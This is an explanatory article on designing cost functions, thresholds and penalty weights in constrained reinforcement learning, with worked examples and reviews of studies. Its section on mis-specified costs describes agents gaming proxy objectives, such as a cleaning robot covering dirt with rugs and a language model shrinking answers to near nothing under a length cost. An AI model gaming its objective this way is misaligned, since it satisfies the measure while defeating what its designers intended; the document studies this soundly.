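# Cost functions in constrained reinforcement learning: why they are hard to design and tune, and what can replace them

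## What must a designer specify in constrained reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to what the agent does, such as ten points for delivering a parcel. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for things the agent should avoid or not do too often. The agent still maximises reward, but only among behaviours whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Typical candidates for this method are robots that work near people and systems that manage a power grid.

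The constrained Markov decision process comes from operations research and is older than modern deep learning. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within fixed bounds. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) had already covered the discounted version of the problem. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI called the model the de facto standard for describing constraints and proposed that research on safe exploration adopt it generally. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still starts from the same definition.

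People rarely state requirements in this form. An operator might want a robot to stay out of the water, or electric vehicles not to crowd a charging station, and someone has to turn that requirement into functions and numbers before training.

### The model, on a small example

Suppose a warehouse robot has to drive to a dock. The state is everything that matters about the present situation, which here is just the floor square the robot is on. In each state the robot picks an action, such as moving to a neighbouring square, and the environment's transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. On a slippery floor the same move might end on different squares, but in this example every move succeeds. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to pick its action in each state.

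The robot earns a reward of 10 once, when it docks, and afterwards it stays parked. To make it hurry, the designer sets a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that a reward at time step t counts for only γ^t of its face value. The expected return of a policy π is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \,\big]$$

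Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot can take two routes. On the short one it docks at step 10, for a return of 10 × 0.99^10, or about 9.04. On the long one it docks at step 20, for a return of about 8.18. The short route crosses wet floor at steps 4, 5 and 6. A robot trained on reward alone will drive through the water because the reward function has no term for it.

The designer therefore writes a cost function c(s, a), which is 1 on a wet square and 0 elsewhere. A yes-or-no cost of this kind is an indicator cost. Its cost value J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, built exactly like the return with c in place of r. The short route has a cost value of 0.99^4 + 0.99^5 + 0.99^6, about 2.85, and the long route has a cost value of 0. Now the designer sets a threshold d, say 2, and the problem becomes

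$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet every limit.

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call limits of this type "value function-based constraints", meaning that the limit applies to the value of a cost, the expected sum J_C, and not to a single step or run. The shorter label "value-based" can mislead, since in reinforcement learning it more often describes algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate the return from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. A value-based constraint does not imply an algorithm of this kind.

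The robot's short route alone breaks the limit, and the long route alone leaves the allowance unused. The best feasible policy chooses between them at random at the first junction, taking the short route with probability 2/2.85, about 0.70, which gives a return of about 8.79. Without constraints there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, but *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) points out, following Altman, that this no longer holds in general for a CMDP. The result may well surprise an operator who asked for a dry robot, because the limit holds only on average. About seven trips in ten go through the water, and each of those trips has a cost of 2.85, above the threshold.

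### What the designer chooses

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) groups what the designer must specify into a "constraint tuple" of a cost function, a discount factor for the cost and a threshold. The cost function alone involves several decisions.

The designer must first specify which events incur a cost in the cost function. In Safety Gym, the collection of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, the user can fill a scene with hazards (dangerous zones on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot should not press, and moving objects called gremlins. The user then chooses, for each kind, whether the agent must satisfy a constraint. One of the ready-made tasks includes a vase but assigns no cost to hitting it, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

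The designer must also decide how much each event costs relative to the others. A cost can be an indicator of unsafe states or, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions, a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary. With a continuous cost, the warehouse robot might incur 0.1 for passing beside the puddle and 1 for driving into it. If several kinds of event occur, the designer must also combine their costs. Safety Gym supplies a separate cost signal for each kind and an aggregate, which is either the sum of all costs or a 0 or 1 indicating whether anything unsafe happened. Ray and colleagues used the 0-or-1 version in their experiments, with one constraint for everything, so entering a hazard and hitting a gremlin in the same step cost 1 in total, the same as pressing one wrong button.

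The threshold is what Ray and colleagues call "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that someone fixes before training. Safety Gym doesn't include one because they regard choosing it as the designer's job. Researchers who compare algorithms often pick a convenient number. Belouadah and colleagues tested their method on nine tasks from a later suite, Safety Gymnasium, and their main comparison uses a threshold of 25 for all nine, although the cost is for excessive speed in five tasks and for entering unsafe regions in the other four. This is reasonable for ranking algorithms, and they also varied the threshold on one task. In a deployed system, the threshold would need to be related to actual harm, and the same number would be unlikely to suit both kinds of cost.

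The designer must also specify the period over which costs add up and how heavily to discount later ones. Wachi and colleagues give cost its own discount factor, which can differ from the one for reward. With a factor of 0.99, a wet square at step 100 counts for 0.37 and one at step 500 for less than 0.01, so a policy can enter wet squares late while adding little to its total cost. Ray and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by summing costs over a finite episode without a discount. Training sometimes departs from the formal definition. Roy and colleagues define cost values with a discount, but in training they take the plain average of the cost over all recorded steps, so late and early violations count equally.

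A designer who adopts the standard CMDP also accepts a limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues describe seven formulations, some of which instead limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, the cost at every step, or, with probability 1, the total cost of a run. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes another variant, which replaces the expected cost with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The robot, for example, must take the long route at least nine times out of ten if its chance of ever touching the water may not exceed 10%, and every time if the cost of each run must stay below 2.

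### Thresholds and penalty weights

A designer can avoid setting a threshold by subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed penalty weight w and training an ordinary agent on r − w·c. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) illustrates how this differs from a constraint, using a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. With a penalty weight, the designer sets the fine in advance and finds out later how many collisions result. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. A constraint lets the designer set an acceptable collision rate instead, and the fine changes during training until the car meets that rate.

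For the warehouse robot, the short route is worth 9.04 − 2.85w and the long route 8.18, so the two are equal when the weight w is about 0.30. The robot always drives through the water at a weight of 0.29 and never does at 0.31. No fixed weight makes the agent prefer the policy whose cost value is 2, because at the switching point every mixture of the two routes is equally good and the agent has no reason to pick the one that meets the limit. A designer also can't work out the 0.30 from the requirement alone, because it depends on the length of the detour, the discount factor and the size of the reward. If the reward for docking were 100 instead of 10, the switching point would be about 3, but a threshold of 2 would still allow the same amount of driving through water. Ray and colleagues make the general point that a designer has no map from a desired safety specification to the correct trade-off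 parameter that can be checked before running the algorithm.

They also argue that there is usually a level at which the system is safe enough, and lowering the cost further brings no meaningful benefit. The threshold marks that level. With a penalty instead, the agent keeps giving up task performance to lower the cost whenever doing so increases its reward minus the penalty.

The designer must still write the cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that a wrong cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a wrong reward function can, so constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere. They reply, partly as conjecture, that a separate list of prohibitions should be easier to learn and to carry from task to task, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That is a fair argument for reusing a good cost function, but it does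 not help much with getting the first one right.

### From cost value to time spent

A threshold of 2 means little until one knows where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure records this. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it for each state s and action a as

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

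which is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The sum over actions is the state density, the quantity with which Qin and colleagues work. At every time step the agent is in some state and takes some action, so the probabilities for that step add up to 1, and total occupancy is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99 this is 100.

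The cost value follows from the occupancy measure in three short steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_C(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \\
&= \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t=s, a_t=a \mid \pi)\, c(s,a) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} c(s,a) \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t=s, a_t=a \mid \pi) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from writing the expected cost at each time step as a sum of probabilities times costs. The third follows from changing the order of the two sums, after which the inner sum is the occupancy measure by definition. The same derivation with r in place of c gives the expected return.

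An indicator cost is easy to interpret because J_C is the total occupancy of the wet squares. A threshold of 2 out of 100 allows the robot to spend 2% of its discounted time in the water, so the short route, at 2.85%, is over the limit. Roy and colleagues explicitly divide the threshold by total occupancy and treat the result as a desired rate. This percentage needs careful reading, though, because the 100 units cover an endless stretch of time, and on the short route about 90 of them fall after the robot has docked. The trip itself lasts ten steps, three of them wet. The percentage also depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, total occupancy is 1,000, so the same threshold of 2 allows only 0.2%.

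With graded costs, this interpretation no longer holds. If a square beside the puddle costs 0.1 and a wet square costs 1, a cost value of 2 may come from spending 2% of discounted time in the water, 20% beside it, or some mixture. Qin and colleagues object to cost functions because meeting the limit on a cost with no clear physical meaning does not guarantee that the system meets its specification. They prefer to bound the density itself.

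Altman also used the identity to reduce a finite CMDP to a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The reduction works because return and cost value are both linear in the occupancy measure, and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. As Karwowski and colleagues set out, the corners of this polytope correspond to deterministic policies. This also explains why the robot flips a coin. A linear function on the polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, but the threshold cuts the polytope with a plane, and the new corners along the cut can be mixtures of deterministic policies.

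### What a multiplier does

The constrained problem has an equivalent without an explicit constraint, the Lagrangian form:

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ replaces the penalty weight, and an algorithm sets it instead of the designer. The algorithm raises λ while the cost value is above d, giving cost more weight relative to reward, and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while the cost value is below d. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the two sums merge into one and the agent can train on r − λ·c as though it were an ordinary reward. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the popularity of value-based constraints.

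For the warehouse robot, the balance is at a λ of about 0.30, where the two routes are equally attractive and the 70:30 mixture uses up the allowance exactly. At that point, λ is the rate at which return rises with the threshold, so raising the threshold by 0.1 would increase the robot's return by about 0.03. Each constraint has its own multiplier, but events grouped under one limit share a multiplier and keep the proportions the designer gave them. If a broken vase and a bumped pillar both cost 1 in the same cost function, adjusting λ cannot make the agent more careful about the vase than about the pillar.

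## Why are costs, weights and thresholds hard to choose by hand?

The weight of 0.30 at which the warehouse robot changes its route applies to only one floor plan, but designers usually want an agent that works on many. Suppose the short route to a goal takes 10 steps and crosses 2 hazard cells, while a detour around them takes 16 steps. The agent earns −1 for each step, which encourages it to hurry, and loses a penalty weight w for each hazard cell it enters. Without discounting, the return is −10 − 2w for the short route and −16 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour only if w exceeds 3. A designer who tries w = 4 will see the agent avoid the hazards and may well keep that weight.

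On the next map the short route is the same, but the detour takes 30 steps. Now 2w must exceed 20, so the weight has to be above 10. With a weight of 4, the agent goes through both hazard cells. The weight has to increase even though the hazards are no more dangerous than before. If the designer instead gives hazard cells an indicator cost and sets the threshold to zero, the agent takes the detour on both maps, because the short route violates the constraint.

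A weight of 1,000 would also produce the detour on both maps, at least for an agent that finds the best policy. But an agent that is still learning often enters hazards. If episodes end after 200 steps, standing still loses only 200 while a single hazard visit loses 1,000, so the agent may settle on not moving. More generally, Roy and colleagues observe that the agent ignores the requirements when weights are low and neglects the main task when they are high. A very large weight also makes the agent more cautious than necessary when a requirement allows some violations, for example when the agent must stay off rough ground only 99% of the time.

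The two maps are a small example of a general problem with rewards, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues describe in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. The agent later meets others, such as a new type of terrain, where the same reward may lead to behaviour nobody wanted. Testing on scenarios that look difficult doesn't reliably prevent this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) compared several ways of choosing the next test environment in experiments with simulated designers, and picking the hardest-looking ones worked less well than actively searching for informative ones. One of the revealing cases was a rather empty road with two human-driven vehicles, where the autonomous car crashed.

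### Searching for weights

If the requirement doesn't determine a weight, a designer can try many weights and keep the best. In 2022 Roy and colleagues, working on video game characters, measured how this search grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. The reward function subtracted one fixed weight for each step the agent spent not looking at the marker, another for each step in lava and a third for each step with too little energy.

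They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination. One requirement took 7 training runs, two took 49 and three took 343. They then evaluated each agent on 1,000 episodes.

With the marker alone, every weight led to a feasible policy, and many of these policies also navigated well. Avoiding lava interfered much more with the main task, and when the agent had to do that too, only two of the 49 runs produced a feasible policy that did well at reaching the goal. The weights were 0.10 and 2.0 in one of these runs (a ratio of 20) and 0.25 and 1.0 in the other (a ratio of 4), so a designer could not have relied on a fixed ratio between them. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded, after more than a billion training steps in total. An equally fine grid for five requirements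 would take 16,807 runs.

A working combination of weights could still lie between the ones tested, because seven values per weight make a coarse grid. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would help somewhat. They also point out that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which represent the policy with a neural network, are not guaranteed to find the best policy for a given reward. Some of the 343 failures may therefore be failures of training. The designer sees only a bad policy and cannot tell whether to change the weights or train for longer.

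Roy and colleagues use the experiment to argue for stating the desired rates directly as constraints. Two years later, in his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy still called reward specification one of the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning to real problems, and he concluded that it has no universal solution. He also notes that most researchers never face the problem, because they report results on benchmarks that come with a reward function.

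### Complaints about cost functions

A designer who replaces penalty weights with a CMDP must still write a cost function, and Qin and colleagues think this has the same weaknesses as choosing weights. They say designers have no systematic way to construct a cost function and rely on engineering intuition. A simple cost may not produce satisfactory behaviour, while a sophisticated one may lack a clear physical meaning. Different environments generally need different cost functions, so designers spend a lot of time on tuning.

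Their motivating case, electric vehicles that share charging stations in Manhattan, illustrates the complaint. Suppose there are three stations and none should hold more than 10 vehicles. The simplest cost is the total number of vehicles charging, with a threshold of 30, but 30 vehicles at one station and none at the others would satisfy it. Squaring the number at each station before adding penalizes crowding more. Three stations with 10 vehicles each then have a cost of 300. If the designer uses this as the threshold, 30 vehicles at one station are far over the limit, with a cost of 900, but 17 at one station and 2 at each of the others are still allowed, with a cost of 297. The squared cost works better, but an operator can no longer tell from a value like 297 how crowded each station is.

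The designer could write a separate cost and threshold for each station. This is manageable for three stations, but Qin and colleagues object to it when there are very many states, each with its own limit.

The complaint about retuning for each environment is less convincing for simple costs. On the two maps with hazards, the indicator cost and its threshold of zero stayed the same, and only the penalty weight had to change. Qin and colleagues make the complaints to motivate their own method, and they give no measurement of tuning time when they state them. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), who also propose an alternative, have since taken a similar view. They write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that even with dedicated engineering, it is too expensive and impractical to construct constraints that accurately reflect all safety requirements. Their examples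 are harder to reduce to an indicator than a hazard cell is. Whether a manoeuvre is uncomfortable, for instance, depends on the whole movement and on who is in the car.

Ray and colleagues argue that separating the requirement from the reward already makes the designer's work easier, which answers part of this. The arena task supports their argument. Its requirement already contains the figures a designer needs to use constraints (90%, 99% and 99%), but not the three weights needed to use penalties.

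Roy and colleagues credit Ray and colleagues with identifying two properties behind this advantage, prioritisation and saturation. Prioritisation means that the agent has to meet the constraints before a higher return counts in its favour. Saturation means that once the agent has met a threshold, it gains nothing by going further below it. Together, these properties let the designer consider one requirement at a time. In the penalty version, every weight is traded off against the reward and all the other weights, so changing one can upset a balance that the designer had already found.

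### Thresholds are also hard to set

This advantage depends on someone being able to state a threshold in advance. If every route on a map crosses a hazard, no policy can meet a threshold of zero, and the designer has to decide how many hazard visits to accept. Roy and colleagues consider intuition a poor guide to thresholds for costs without a natural unit. They cite experiments from 2020 in which Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained an agent without constraints, using the standard algorithm PPO, to see the range of cost values before choosing thresholds and running their constrained method.

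This is a practical way to find a limit that constrains the agent but can be met. It does not determine how much cost is acceptable. If an unconstrained robot hits 100 obstacles per episode, a threshold of 50 will constrain it, but 50 collisions may still be too many. The procedure also requires a place where the unconstrained agent can act unsafely without causing harm, which in practice means a simulator.

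Li and colleagues used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium to test what happens without this adjustment. In three of them, a simulated robot runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 on every time step that it exceeds a speed limit. In the other three, Goal, Push and Button, a robot has to reach a target, push a box to a target or press the correct button, and each collision adds a cost of 1. Their main experiments used thresholds of 5 for the running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the experiments with a threshold of 20 for all six tasks. The table gives the results for a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the only method in their comparison that had access to the true costs. It omits Goal, whose threshold did not change.

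| Task | Original threshold | Return | Cost | Return with threshold 20 | Cost with threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 4.82 | 2,803 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 4.88 | 3,075 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 5.03 | 6,248 | 19.68 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

On Push and Button, the lower threshold removed most of the return. The method with the true costs kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. The other three methods, which learn the cost from preferences, ended between 0.73 and 1.90 on Push and between −2.73 and 1.97 on Button. Li and colleagues write that every method collapsed to near zero, making the methods impossible to tell apart, but this slightly overstates the drop for the method with the true costs. One of the other methods had already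 scored −2.01 on Button with the threshold of 40, so the lower threshold explains little of its failure.

In the running tasks, raising the threshold from 5 to 20 increased the return by 7% at most, but the robots used the whole allowance and exceeded the speed limit about four times as often. A designer who looked only at returns would hardly notice that the threshold was too loose.

Li and colleagues set each task's threshold according to its difficulty, which they describe as standard practice, because a loose limit makes an easy task uninformative and a tight limit makes a hard task infeasible. This would be an odd way to set a safety requirement, since the robot in the Button task is allowed twice as many collisions as the robot in the Goal task only because its task is harder. An operator who instead based the limit on the damage a collision does might find that no useful policy meets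 it.

### How experts design rewards in practice

Two studies of how specialists write reward functions suggest that experience does not protect designers from these difficulties, though both concern rewards rather than CMDP costs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. It examined ten in detail, usually with help from their authors.

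A driving reward has to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number, although passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh them differently. The measures can also overlap. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs counts the same damage twice, which makes the total penalty for a collision harder to work out.

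Knox and colleagues then applied some simple checks. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those the car that crashed scored higher.

Another check is to work out how often a car could crash and still score as well as one that stays parked. Suppose that staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns −20. A car that completes two trips for every crash then scores the same as a parked one. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one collision every 25 km, counting the half trip that ends in the crash. To require 100,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 10,000 times the reward for arriving, and few people would choose such a number by feel. The nine published reward functions were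 all far too lenient. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but neither point makes much difference to a gap this large.

A single hand-picked weight is awkward because the weight that helps an agent to learn may be far below the weight that expresses what people want from the finished system. Knox and colleagues consider the argument that penalties should be lenient because an agent that drives badly at first might correctly learn from a severe penalty that it should not drive at all, and so never improve. They reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

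For eight of the ten papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers how the reward function had been designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This probably removes the most obvious faults, but it tunes the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test scenarios, and others may later use the reward with different ones. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so later designers would have had trouble learning from the rest.

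Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this kind of tuning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They also ran experiments in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues obtained 5,196 candidate reward functions by choosing these numbers from a limited set of values.

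Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by how well the trained agents did on the real task, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate (the size of each update to the algorithm's estimates) or the algorithm. The rankings before and after a change were largely uncorrelated. Some reward functions that worked very well in one setting worked badly in another. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

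They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world. Of them, 68% overfitted their reward functions to the algorithm or settings they chose. More seriously, 53% wrote reward functions that did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have behaved quite differently from how the expert intended.

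Booth and colleagues attribute part of this to a misunderstanding of rewards. The experts tended to rate how good each action was in each state, while the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The same mistake is easy to make with costs. In the warehouse, the robot can get a lower total cost by driving through the puddle, even if the cost of each square seems sensible on its own. If each square beside the puddle costs 0.1 and each square in it costs 1, then without discounting, a route through three wet squares costs 3, while a dry route with 40 squares along the puddle's edge costs 4.

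In constrained reinforcement learning, these findings apply directly to penalty weights, which are part of a reward function. Knox and colleagues say their checks work equally well for cost functions, but they mean the costs used in planning and control theory, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A CMDP's costs also add up over time, so rating squares one by one is risky there too. The evidence is less direct for thresholds, because nobody was asked to set one in either study. A limit on collisions would at least have made explicit the risk tolerance that Knox and colleagues had to calculate from the driving rewards.

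Knox and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches stakeholders' interests. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of possible outcomes with the preferences the reward function implies. This gives designers more definite evidence than their impression of an agent from a few test runs. According to the paper, the result may be unreliable if the preferences people state do not accurately reflect what they believe.

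## What happens when the cost function is wrong?

A constrained agent can stay under its threshold and still do what the designer wanted to prevent. The usual cause is mis-specification, a gap between the written requirement and the intended one. The cost function may leave out a harm, measure something that only resembles the requirement, or have a shape that pushes the agent too far. The threshold may be wrong, or the cost may give the agent a reason to end an episode early. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on rewards, and only part of it applies to costs.

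### Harms that no cost covers

The warehouse robot's cost function has a term only for wet floor. If someone leaves a box of glassware on the long route, the robot will drive over it whenever that saves time. Its cost will still be 0, so the designer cannot see the damage in the training figures.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a larger case in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where the reward was wrong instead of the cost. In a simulated epidemic, an agent could tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules each day. The true reward covered health, the economy and political cost, but the agent trained on a version without the political cost. Agents with larger neural networks imposed strict rules earlier, before intensive-care wards showed strain. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so these agents did well on everything in their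 reward. They did worse on the true reward, which counts the unrest that strict rules may provoke when people see little sign of infection.

Leaving something out of a reward or cost function is sometimes harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may skip the kitchen, but no change that raises its reward can lower the total value of the rooms it cleans. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. For an omission to be harmless, the omitted items together must not be worth more than any single item that remains. This is easier to ensure for rooms, which the robot cleans once, than for harms that add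 up, because scuffing a wall on every trip may eventually do more damage than one rare collision.

### Proxies the agent can satisfy without doing the job

Designers often can't measure the requirement itself, so they use a proxy, a similar quantity that is easier to measure. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built an environment where the two differ. A robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. The proxy reward is the number of floor cells that don't look dirty to a sensor. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

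Osei first trained an agent on the proxy alone, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing. It earned a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24, but its true reward was 0. A second agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Its proxy reward was also 23, but it covered nothing and delivered 2 of the 4 units.

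The cost has an exact relation to the two rewards. If the proxy is the increase in the sensor's count over an episode, then

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

The proof follows from what can happen to each unit of dirt:

| Unit of dirt at the end of the episode | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on the floor, uncovered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
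| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the proxy equals the sum of the other two numbers, so the same holds for the whole floor. The robot carries at most one unit, so a single charge at the end is enough for the last row. Therefore, if the cost could never exceed some number K in any episode, the true reward would be at least the proxy minus K. Osei derives this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a limit. The second agent had a fixed penalty weight of 2 and no threshold, so the experiment tests a penalty, not a CMDP.

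The identity also means that anyone who can write this cost function could have written the true reward instead, because subtracting the cost from the proxy gives the true reward. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent would therefore in effect train on the true reward, apart from the effect of discounting and a small extra reward that guided it towards dirt and the bin. With a weight of 2, it trains on the true reward minus the cost. Osei correctly stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, but the designer already had to know enough to write it. In a real building, the cheap sensor can't distinguish a rug from a clean floor, so a cost for covering dirt would require a better sensor.

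The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost either. Osei aimed the cost at already known exploits and used only one floor layout. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. This suggests that the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement. A fair test would give both agents the same demonstrations and the same amount of training.

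Two reported figures also need correcting. The sensor's count starts at 20 because it excludes the bin and the four dirty cells, so the first agent's stated gain of 2 would bring it to 22, not 23. The second agent had a total cost of 1 without covering anything, so it must have finished with an undelivered unit, although Osei writes that it abandoned none.

### A cost with the wrong shape

The clearest recent example with an actual constraint comes from language models, which produce text in short pieces called tokens. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with an average answer length of at most B tokens. The standard Lagrangian method gives an answer of L tokens a linear cost of (L − B)/B. With a budget of 550 tokens, the cost is 1 for an answer of 1,100 tokens, −0.5 for one of 275 and about −0.99 for one of 5. A negative cost is a bonus,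 so the model gains by shortening answers that are already within the budget, even if they are wrong.

When Liu and colleagues used this cost on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the model's accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8% and its average answer shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The multiplier falls once answers are shorter than the budget, which should correct the problem, but by then the policy has already changed.

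The training algorithm, GRPO, probably made the collapse sharper. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, the scores differ only because the answers differ in length, and the division cancels the multiplier. Even a tiny multiplier then pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one would.

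Liu and colleagues avoided the collapse with a clipped cost, max((L − B)/B, 0). Every answer within the budget has a cost of 0, so shortening it further doesn't lower the cost. They still adjust the multiplier using the unclipped average length.

The model with the linear cost recovered later in training. The table shows results after training, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is the same size.

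| Model and budget | Version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 550 | Before training | 37.89% | 747 |
| Qwen, 550 | Linear cost | 37.18% | 576 |
| Qwen, 550 | Clipped cost | 37.24% | 566 |
| DeepScaleR, 1,500 | Before training | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR, 1,500 | Linear cost | 47.37% | 3,281 |
| DeepScaleR, 1,500 | Clipped cost | 48.33% | 2,119 |

On Qwen, the two costs led to almost the same final model, so the fall to 8% was temporary. DeepScaleR also collapsed early in training with the linear cost, and stopping either run during its collapse would have left a useless model. By the end of training, DeepScaleR's answers were about 55% longer with the linear cost than with the clipped cost.

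Clipping changes the problem slightly, and the theoretical guarantee on how much reward this can lose is weak. Liu and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of their algorithm, that the loss in expected reward is at most the budget B divided by the length of the longest permitted answer. With a budget of 2,000 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the loss could be as much as 0.5, where a correct answer is worth 1. They describe the bound as conservative.

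### Thresholds and what an average hides

Suppose a robot completes 40 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe area. It stays out of the area for 39 episodes and spends the whole of the other one inside it. Its average cost is 1,000/40 = 25, so it meets a threshold of 25, the value that Belouadah and colleagues used. A robot that spends 25 steps in the area in every episode has the same average. If the harm is wear on the tyres, the two robots do equally well, but if the area is full of people, the one bad episode may be unacceptable. Tightening the threshold to 5 would still allow one such episode in every 200. A limit on each episode or each step can rule it out, but that is a different kind of constraint from a limit on the average.

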